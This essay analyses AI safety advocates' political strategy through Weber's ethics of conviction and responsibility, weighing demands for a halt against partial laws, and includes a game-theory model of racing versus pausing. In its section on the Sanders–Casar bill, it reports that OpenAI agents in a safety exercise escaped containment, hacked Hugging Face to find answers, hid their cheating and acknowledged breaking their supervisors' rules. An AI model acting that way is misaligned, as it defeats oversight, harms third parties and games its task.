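# Conviction and Responsibility in the Political Strategy of AI Safety Advocates

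## Weber's two ethics and the choice facing AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to act because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. They broadly agree about the danger but disagree about what to ask for. In September 2026 the United States Congress received two different requests within a week. In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organisations listed the minimum terms they would accept in a federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a law was a realistic prospect, because senators of both parties were then discussing a bill in the Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and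 Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI had signed the letter, credited the two sponsors with taking the danger seriously but would not endorse the ban. He wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

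Disagreements of this kind are much older than AI, and the usual terms for them come from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in what he said, and it would be careless to conclude from it that the side asking for less must be the responsible one.

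### The lecture in Munich

Weber gave the lecture on 28 January 1919 to a students' association in Munich that had invited him. The previous November, Germany had signed an armistice and revolutionaries had overthrown the Bavarian monarchy. The socialist Kurt Eisner now led Bavaria's government. Two weeks before the lecture, soldiers in Berlin had killed the communist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg after a failed rising. An assassin killed Eisner a month after the lecture, as History Today's *World Wide Weber* recounts. Part of the audience sympathised with the revolution, and Weber directly addressed those students as sharing in its "intoxication".

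Weber came to the two ethics through a dispute over publishing government documents. Eisner's government was releasing papers from the Bavarian archives that helped the Allies to blame Germany alone for the war, according to *Participant Observation at Its Best* (2016), an essay on an ethnography blog. Supporters of publication appealed to a duty to tell the truth whatever the consequences. Weber thought publication would make the truth harder to establish, because one-sided confessions would stir up passion and invite abuse. He thought non-partisan investigators working through every country's records might have established more of it. For him, the decisive point was that people who treat truthfulness as an absolute duty do not ask what happens when they obey it.

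Weber took absolute ethics more seriously than many of the people who quoted it. The Sermon on the Mount requires believers to turn the other cheek, even when the attacker has no right to strike. A saint can live by that rule with dignity, provided he follows it completely. A politician must follow the opposite rule and resist evil by force, or he is responsible when evil wins. This matters for the argument about AI because it makes politicians answerable for what they let happen as well as for what they do.

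From such cases Weber drew his general distinction. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction acts on a principle and does not hold himself answerable for what follows from it. In religious terms, "The Christian does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord". Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility holds himself answerable for the foreseeable consequences of his political acts. (Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, in their English translation of 1946, wrote "ethic of ultimate ends" where Weber had *Gesinnungsethik*. "Ethic of conviction" is closer to the German.)

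Weber's example of the ethic of conviction was a syndicalist, a socialist who wants to bring down capitalism through the direct action of trade unions. Even if you prove to him that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and set back his own class, he will carry on. If things turn out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. He feels responsible only for keeping protest alive, and his action has value as an example. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility takes account of people's ordinary failings and has no right to assume that they are good. He holds himself responsible for the results of his actions that he could have foreseen.

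Weber did not equate conviction with irresponsibility or responsibility with opportunism. A responsible politician can have firm principles, but he and the syndicalist would accept different reasons to stop.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Weber denied that a person with good aims could follow conviction in politics and do no harm, because politics involves force. He defined the state by its claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force, and politics as seeking a share in that power or influence over it. Everyone who enters politics therefore works with force, including people who would never strike anyone themselves.

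Force has effects that its user does not choose. A leader who wants to establish justice by force needs followers, and they need rewards, whether office and spoils or revenge and the pleasure of feeling righteous. What the leader achieves then depends more on their motives than on his own. After a victory, a crusader's followers tend to become ordinary spoils hunters. Weber's colleague F. W. Förster believed that only good can come from good and only evil from evil. Weber replied that the whole course of history contradicts this, and that anyone who cannot see that is a political infant.

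A follower of the ethic of conviction has few consistent options. He can renounce every morally dangerous means, as a saint does, and stay out of politics. If he grants that some end justifies some dangerous means, he has to ask how likely the end is and what harm the means will do, which is reasoning about consequences. Weber observed that people commonly do neither. Preachers of love against violence would suddenly call for one last violent act to abolish all violence, much as German officers had told their men before every offensive that it would be the last. He also cited the revolutionary socialists who, during the First World War, would have chosen several more years of fighting followed by revolution over an immediate peace without one. They would have done so even though, in his view, any trained socialist knew that the revolution could not yet produce a socialist economy, only a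 bourgeois one cleared of its feudal remnants.

This reasoning applies to campaigners for AI laws because a law works by coercion. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced prison terms of up to twenty years for violators, along with measures such as export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. Someone who supports a ban from the purest motives is still asking the state to use force, and may be wrong about the effects. For instance, development might move to a country that takes fewer precautions. The same reasoning applies to supporters of weaker laws. If a licensing scheme reassures the public while companies go on to build something lethal, the people who negotiated the scheme share the blame, at least if they could have foreseen this.

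Weber told the students that no ethics in the world can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies a dangerous means. An ethic of responsibility therefore does not settle such cases, and the responsible politician has to make an estimate, act on it and answer for the result.

### "Here I stand"

Weber introduced the two ethics in the last part of the lecture and at first called them irreconcilably opposed, which makes them look like a choice between one and the other. He also held that nobody can tell anyone else which to follow, or when. Near the end he qualified the opposition. He suspected that nine in ten of the many conviction politicians the revolution had brought out were "windbags" who had no idea what they were taking on. He was moved instead by a mature person who feels responsible for consequences with heart and soul, acts accordingly, and at some point says "Here I stand;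 I can do no other", words that tradition attributes to Martin Luther when he refused to recant before the Diet of Worms in 1521. Weber thought that anyone who is not spiritually dead might one day be in that position. To this extent, he concluded, the two ethics complete each other, and only a person who has both can have the calling for politics.

Weber's wording leaves open what the responsible politician is doing at that moment. He may have stopped calculating because there is an act he will not commit whatever it would gain, or he may still be calculating and have concluded that one more concession would destroy what he went into politics to protect. In either case, he has considered the consequences of refusing and accepted the blame for them, and the windbag has done neither.

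Conviction also matters well before any moment of refusal. Weber had earlier said that a politician needs passion for a cause, along with a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion, and he regarded the choice of cause as a matter of faith. A politician who cared about nothing could not tell a good consequence from a bad one.

The final paragraph of Weber's lecture contains a motto for each camp in the AI dispute. Advocates who draft amendments could quote his description of politics as "a strong and slow boring of hard boards". Two sentences later he says that people would never have attained the possible if they had not again and again reached for the impossible, which campaigners for a ban could quote. Weber says all historical experience confirms this, but he gives no examples. It is a factual claim that the history of actual movements could support or contradict.

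### Demands and reasons

Weber's ethics of conviction and responsibility sort people by their reasons for acting, and either ethic can lead someone to demand a halt to AI development or to negotiate for a partial measure. The usual application of Weber to AI, which assigns demands for a halt to conviction and negotiation to responsibility, is therefore mistaken. The table below crosses the two ethics with the two demands. A halt is any stop to frontier development, temporary or permanent, and a partial measure is a law or agreement that its own supporters think insufficient to remove the danger.

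| | Reason: principle (ethic of conviction) | Reason: expected consequences (ethic of responsibility) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand: a halt** | An engineer resigns and campaigns for a ban because nobody may stake other people's lives on an experiment they never agreed to. She would campaign in the same way if she knew that she would fail and that her failure would help the companies. | A campaigner thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that safety audits would not prevent it. He demands a ban because he expects any weaker law to leave the outcome as it was. |
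| **Demand: a partial measure** | A transparency group backs a law that makes companies publish their safety tests, because the public has a right to know. It knows the law will not remove the danger, and would back it even if publication helped reckless rivals to catch up. | A lobbyist would prefer a halt and sees no votes for one. She backs compulsory audits because they can pass this year and because she expects them to expose problems in time for Congress to do more. |

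Weber's example of the syndicalist provides a test for where real people belong in the table. Suppose an advocate saw good evidence that their demand would make a catastrophe more likely. They are following conviction if they would keep the demand anyway, and responsibility if they would drop it.

Some supporters of the ban clearly based their case on consequences. Fortune reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path and a ban would be a positive change. If he is right about the path, a smaller law that leaves it open is hard to defend by its results, and asking for one would be irresponsible. Other statements are harder to classify. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely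 wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He may have meant that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity, or that these particular odds are bad, and many people believe both without ever needing to distinguish them.

Two people can share an ethic of responsibility and still make opposite demands, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if Congress does nothing. They agree that an audit bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing, that a ban has a 4 per cent chance, and that a ban would cut the risk to 5 per cent. The first person thinks audits would cut the risk to 27 per cent. By her estimate, the audit bill would reduce the expected risk by 1.5 percentage points (half of 3) and the ban by 1 point (4 per cent of 25), so she works for audits. The second thinks audits would cut the risk only to 29 per cent. By his estimate,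 the audit bill would reduce the expected risk by half a point and the ban still by 1 point, so he works for the ban. They disagree only about how much audits would reduce the risk, which is a question of fact.

This calculation treats the two campaigns as separate, though each might affect the other. A loud demand for a ban might make an audit bill look moderate, or it might frighten off the bill's sponsors. A weak law might prepare the way for a strong one or use up the public's interest. Nor can anyone measure a 4 per cent chance of passage. Weber made politicians answerable for foreseeable consequences, but the effects of an AI law ten years on are only loosely foreseeable. When estimates are this uncertain, people can talk themselves into the ones they like. A lobbyist who enjoys her access to senators has a motive to overrate small laws, and a campaigner who enjoys applause has a motive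 to overrate the chances of a large one. Weber called vanity the politician's daily enemy for much the same reason, because it draws him away from the facts and towards the impression he makes.

### The groups and their terms

Three of the main organisations campaign publicly for a halt or something close to it. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* described them in November 2025. PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, is a network of local groups that holds small protests and calls for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders set it up in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, lobbies legislators instead of holding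 demonstrations and has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent two decades studying how to control superintelligent machines and now argues for an international halt to their development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, builds coalitions that can include the industry. Its *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* describes a 2024 letter in which more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asked Congress to establish the government's AI testing body in law. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, supports state AI laws and opposes attempts in Congress to override them.

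A group's usual demand is a poor guide to what its people will sign. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the September letter on minimum terms as an individual. Someone who wants a halt could consistently sign it if they thought binding standards would do some good in the meantime without making a halt harder to get, but would have had reason to refuse if they expected the opposite effect on a halt.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to developing more capable frontier AI, usually until stated safety conditions are met. A *ban* is a prohibition with no end date, usually on superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator has written its rules. The effect of a pause depends mostly on the conditions for lifting it, since a pause with conditions that no company can meet amounts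 to a ban. The scope of a ban depends mostly on how it defines what it forbids. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is broader than the ordinary sense of the word.

A law is a *partial measure* if the person supporting it thinks more is needed. An audit law is therefore partial for someone who thinks only a halt would be enough, but not for someone who thinks audits suffice. State laws on frontier AI are the main American examples. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September, the lead sponsors of three of these laws warned that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue. The sponsors evidently did not think their own laws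 had dealt with the problem.

*Preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters want one predictable national standard, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework. Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the state laws and put little in their place. More than 130 groups objected to one preemption bill in June 2026, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Safety advocates often have to accept preemption to get a deal, because a federal bill may offer new safeguards in return for ending existing state ones.

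The *Overton window* is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed. The term comes from Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, who held that politicians mostly choose policies within this range and that outsiders have to shift it. Advocates of a halt often say they are shifting it. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But Fortune reported that his bill faced long odds in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

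## The case for demanding a halt

People who demand a halt to frontier AI development make four independent arguments. They say that advocates who want a halt should say so, that weaker laws would leave most of the danger in place, that a halt looks impossible partly because few people ask for one, and that stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little. Only the first argument, which is about honesty, clearly belongs to Weber's ethic of conviction. The others are about consequences, so evidence can count against them.

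### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. The companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly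 supported doing so. The 2023 letter had set a minimum length for its pause, but this prohibition would be permanent if its conditions were never met.

On 25 March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The text from his office quotes both the letter and the statement among its reasons. In September he and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. By then they could also point to an actual loss of control. During a safety exercise that summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors'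 rules.

The bill text that the sponsors released on 23 September drops their earlier summary's reference to systems that only match human performance. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. So that officials can act before such a system exists, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call listed some of these, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. On a strict reading, the item on deception would already cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

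The Act would also immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The pause could therefore end before anyone had learned to make the systems safe. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early with hasty appointments and weak rules.

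Sanders and Casar proposed the "corporate death penalty" for companies that commit violations, in addition to the prison terms. They compared the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built illegally.

### Honesty

Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in 2023, after discussing a pause with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. They had found that too many of these people wanted AI progress to stop but asked for smaller measures instead, because they thought a stop was infeasible and feared that asking for one would make them lose their influence over the smaller measures. These people chose their words to avoid an outright lie, but Leahy and Gabe still called it lying, because the speakers could predict that their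 listeners would come away believing something false.

Leahy and Gabe were referring to a false belief about what experts want. In 2023 some AI companies and researchers were promoting responsible scaling policies, voluntary commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private wish for a stop. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, people repeatedly told them that they held a minority view within AI safety, and the companies used this against them. If they were right, each cautious adviser made it harder for the next one to speak up.

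Leahy and Gabe asked whether someone should be honest even when honesty seems to him to raise the chance of doom, and they answered yes. This is an ethic of conviction, and it concerns the same duty of truthfulness that Weber discussed in Munich. But they also argued from consequences, saying that evasion by leaders spreads to their staff and harms potential allies whom the leaders never meet, and that open coordination would gain more time than any scaling policy.

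The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, was that withholding an opinion is not lying. The commenter imagined someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. She deceives nobody unless she misrepresents her preference elsewhere. Similarly, an advocate can believe that a perfect society would pause but that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in ours.

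This answers the charge that asking for the second-best is dishonest in itself, but staying silent can still be misleading. A lobbyist misleads a senator if she changes the subject when he asks whether an audit law would make AI safe. Another commenter thought something like this had happened at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. A fellow witness, Gary Marcus, objected that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The commenter considered this a lie of omission.

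Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a moderate is hiding a belief or does not hold it. One reader asked whether most staff at the organisations under attack thought that continuing AI development carried a more than 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. If they did not, they were not hiding that belief by taking a moderate position.

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a more practical case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners can often tell when a speaker is holding something back, so a softened warning sounds "fishy". He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares replied that politicians such as Ted Cruz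 and J. D. Vance still talked about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favour to its largest firms. He thought this natural, because people who expect everyone to die do not usually ask for measures as mild as annual reports. He conceded that the evidence was consistent with both his view and the drafter's.

Soares's newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication, and five praised it strongly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they come from a selected group, and most elected officials they approached declined to comment. Survey experiments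 are a better guide to how the wider public responds to such warnings.

Soares asks for less than his title might suggest. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a person can do politely. In his view, an advocate can tell a senator what she believes, offer to explain it, and meanwhile work with the senator wherever their interests overlap. She could therefore meet his standard and still spend her career on an audit bill, as long as she said plainly that she thought it inadequate. The duty of honesty gives her a reason to say that she wants a halt, but whether she should also campaign for one depends on what the audit bill would achieve.

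### Sufficiency

MIRI thinks a bill of that kind would achieve very little. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They reason that AI will not stop at human ability. In Go, it went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest. They argue that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones, which would be lethal. They think a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent extinction.

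If they are right, most partial measures do not address the cause of the danger. A reporting law tells officials what a company is building, and an audit finds some of its faults. Neither shows anyone how to control a machine more capable than its makers, and the company remains free to build one. Advocates could get every bill they drafted passed and still lose everything they wanted to protect. Sanders made the same point in a statement that Stan quoted, saying that when a car is heading for a cliff, slowing down is not enough and the driver has to brake.

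The argument is much weaker for someone with a lower estimate of the risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as saying he would advise governments to assume a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, though he has also put the risk above 50 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and attributes half of it to careless engineering could reasonably count a good inspection law as a great success. The sufficiency argument also depends on the claim that nobody yet has a method of controlling AI that inspectors could check.

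Demanding a halt also tempts people to treat every incomplete measure as worthless. Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued for slowing AI down, called this a bad mental habit in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her view, people who worry about AI tend to assume that a rule does nothing unless it stops every dangerous project, when most effects in the real world are a matter of degree. A law that delays a dangerous system by two years gives researchers time they might use well.

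The same objection applies to the Sanders–Casar bill by its own supporters' logic. A ban in one country would leave everyone exposed to superintelligence built in another, so the Act is a partial measure by MIRI's standard, at least until other governments join.

### Feasibility

In 2022, Grace objected mainly to a double standard. She wrote that people who feared AI had for years been willing to try designing a godlike, perfectly good machine to protect the world from a bad one, yet thought it absurdly ambitious to ask researchers not to build the dangerous machine. She had no firm view on any particular way of slowing AI down, but thought the first guess about the general idea should be a strong "probably".

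Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Researchers working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own experiments and then agreed guidelines that prohibited some of them. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic alteration of humans, although either might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Grace argued that such coordination does not need a world government. It can come from stigma, or simply from people realising that something, such as eating sand, would hurt them.

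These cases show that restraint is common, but few of them closely resemble AI. No government thought that cloning people would give it military supremacy, and no company had tens of billions of dollars at stake in it. Nuclear weapons are a closer military parallel. The world limited how many countries acquired them, but did not get the first countries that had them to give them up.

Campaigners for a pause add that whether one is feasible depends on who demands it. They distinguish an inside game of advising officials and companies from an outside game of public pressure, and think AI safety advocates have neglected the outside game. They say "Pause AI" works as a public demand because it is short and hard to misread, whereas a company can interpret "regulate AI" however it likes. A pause would also require developers to prove that a system is safe before building it, instead of requiring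 everyone else to prove it dangerous. The campaigners want to start early because nobody knows how long it takes to build public support, or exactly where the last safe stopping point is.

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that persuading people that AI is dangerous now matters less than making it an issue that decides their votes. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. In Wiblin's account, politicians especially fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning.

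A demand that began as an open letter reached Congress as a bill three and a half years later, so politicians can clearly propose more than they once could. How much campaigners contributed is harder to say, because AI itself changed in that time and the Hugging Face attack independently strengthened the case for a halt. A bill is also much easier to propose than to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that this one went to a Republican-controlled Congress while President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

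### Asymmetry

By November 2026, Grace was arguing that sophisticated people in her circle worried about the wrong mistake. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she wrote that they feared over-regulation and regulation that was not exactly right, but that the stakes of too much regulation were minuscule beside the stakes of too little. She thought a badly designed rule would most often slow AI down by accident, which she counted as too much regulation. She also thought a society that stopped AI was unlikely to forget about it for an extremely long time. She compared the worry to that of a man on fire who does not want to be put out in case he can never get warm again.

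Three weeks later, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) made the opposing case in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The essay argues that AI progress depends in the short run on a large wave of investment, and that a pause would probably end this wave because investors are easily frightened. It adds that restarting the investment would be difficult. The essay treats never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

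The disagreement is about how much a halt would reduce the risk and how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence now carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and that waiting would cut this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with one in which it is safe. Ignoring losses from the delay itself, a halt is then worthwhile if the chance of never restarting is below about 22 per cent. If a future without superintelligence is half as good as one with safe superintelligence, the limit rises to 50 per cent. Someone who is fairly content with the world as it is can therefore accept a halt that an enthusiast for superintelligence would refuse, even if they agree about the danger.

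One of Grace's examples from 2022 counts against her here. She reported that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can restrain a valuable technology, but also that they can do so for decades with terrible harm. That harm would still be small next to extinction, so the asymmetry still holds if the risk is as large as she thinks.

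A rule that slows only the more careful developers would be a more serious problem for Grace's argument. In 2022 she herself reported the objection that pressure from safety advocates falls mostly on American companies and on the people most willing to listen, so reckless developers might build advanced AI first. Such a rule could raise the risk of catastrophe, in which case it would belong on the dangerous side of her comparison.

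### When states would choose to stop

Critics of a halt say that each government would rather keep racing, whatever the others do. Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model to test this. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. In the model, two states trying to develop superintelligence each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss, C, which can be larger than 1 because the harm of extinction may exceed the benefit of any victory.

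Racing makes a state more likely to win but leaves a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Who wins also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can develop superintelligence. The greater this uncertainty, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning.

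If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1,

where B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, the advantage that comes from racing, and R is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival races, the condition for pausing is stricter:

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally matched states, using the three combinations of W and σ that the paper illustrates.

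| Conditions | Lowest C at which pausing is best if the rival pauses | Lowest C at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between the two figures, each pauses if it expects the other to and races if it does not, so the outcome depends on diplomacy. The critics are therefore right only when governments consider the harm from a catastrophe fairly low. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of that harm have been rising, and cite the 2023 international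 summit on AI safety and the state testing institutes that followed. But the outcome depends on the views of current leaders. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which suggests that he sees W as close to 1.

The model's weakest assumption is that a pause is perfectly safe and still ends with one of the two states controlling a superintelligence. This amounts to slower and flawless development. It removes the central difficulty in the sufficiency argument, which is that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, however long they take. The result therefore supports a pause for safety work more than a permanent ban, under which neither state would ever collect the prize. The model also assumes that both states face the same known C, whereas real governments may disagree widely about it and misjudge each other's views. The authors suggest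 adding such beliefs in later work.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a halt in a state's interest may still fail if nobody can check that others are keeping to it. Enforcement within one country looks manageable. Wiblin argues that the American government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence if this were its top priority. Only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise. They also need complex machines that cost tens of billions of dollars, and inspectors can find machines on that scale.

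A fixed threshold such as the Act's 10²⁵ operations is less secure. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, so the limit would permit more capable systems each year unless the department kept lowering it. Ideas for better training methods are also much harder to monitor than data centres. An enforceable pause might therefore weaken after some years, but it would still help researchers who needed that time.

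Other countries are the harder problem. After the statement of October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. The Act would begin the American pause immediately and have the new department and the State Department seek agreements abroad. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

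Whether pausing first is reckless depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. Trump said in the same speech that it was leading China "by a lot". Suppose this means that America would win nine times out of ten if both countries raced. Under the assumptions in the top row of the table, America would do best to pause, even if China kept racing, once it judged losing control to be about as bad as a safe victory was good. Its chance of winning would fall from 90 to about 67 per cent, but it would avoid the risk from its own haste. China, with little to lose by gambling, would keep racing until it judged losing control to be about 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory was good. An American pause could therefore be in America's interest and still leave the world exposed to a Chinese accident, so a domestic ban needs a treaty to follow it.

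## The case for pursuing what can pass

Many advocates doubt that a campaign for a halt would ever lead to a treaty. They prefer to pursue measures that a legislature or an AI company might accept soon, such as safety reports and outside testing. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, has defended this approach from his experience of arguing with AI companies' staff. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the political case for it. Leicht is more hopeful about the current course than most safety advocates, but he addresses his argument to people who may care only about preventing a catastrophe.

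Both men made predictions before public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026. On 9 September a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views five days later, when *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

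### Marginal gains

Shlegeris spends most of his time on safeguards that a company could adopt even with a low safety budget, and on getting companies to raise that budget slightly. He pursues these small changes because each one that is adopted reduces the risk a little, while a large demand that fails does not reduce it at all.

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht proposes a three-step plan for governments. First, they would require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, and hire people who can interpret what the companies disclose. Next, they would build up a closely supervised market of independent assessors to hold companies to their promises. Last, they would use the assessors' findings to write narrow rules for any remaining problems. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to pick one decisive measure.

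He also notes that Congress seldom passes a proposal as written. A weakened reporting law is usually still worth something, but he argues that a weakened pause could be worse than nothing, because its value depends on its hardest part, an enforceable treaty. Politicians who had the votes for a domestic pause before an election would pass it and promise to deal with the rest later. Computing power, money and researchers would then gather in a country that had not joined, and one such country would be enough to undermine the pause. If he is right, a campaign for a halt does the most harm when it wins only part of what it asks for.

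The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would take that chance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He and Leicht disagree about whether a country that has paused can restart in time, and about how much safety anyone can gain without a treaty.

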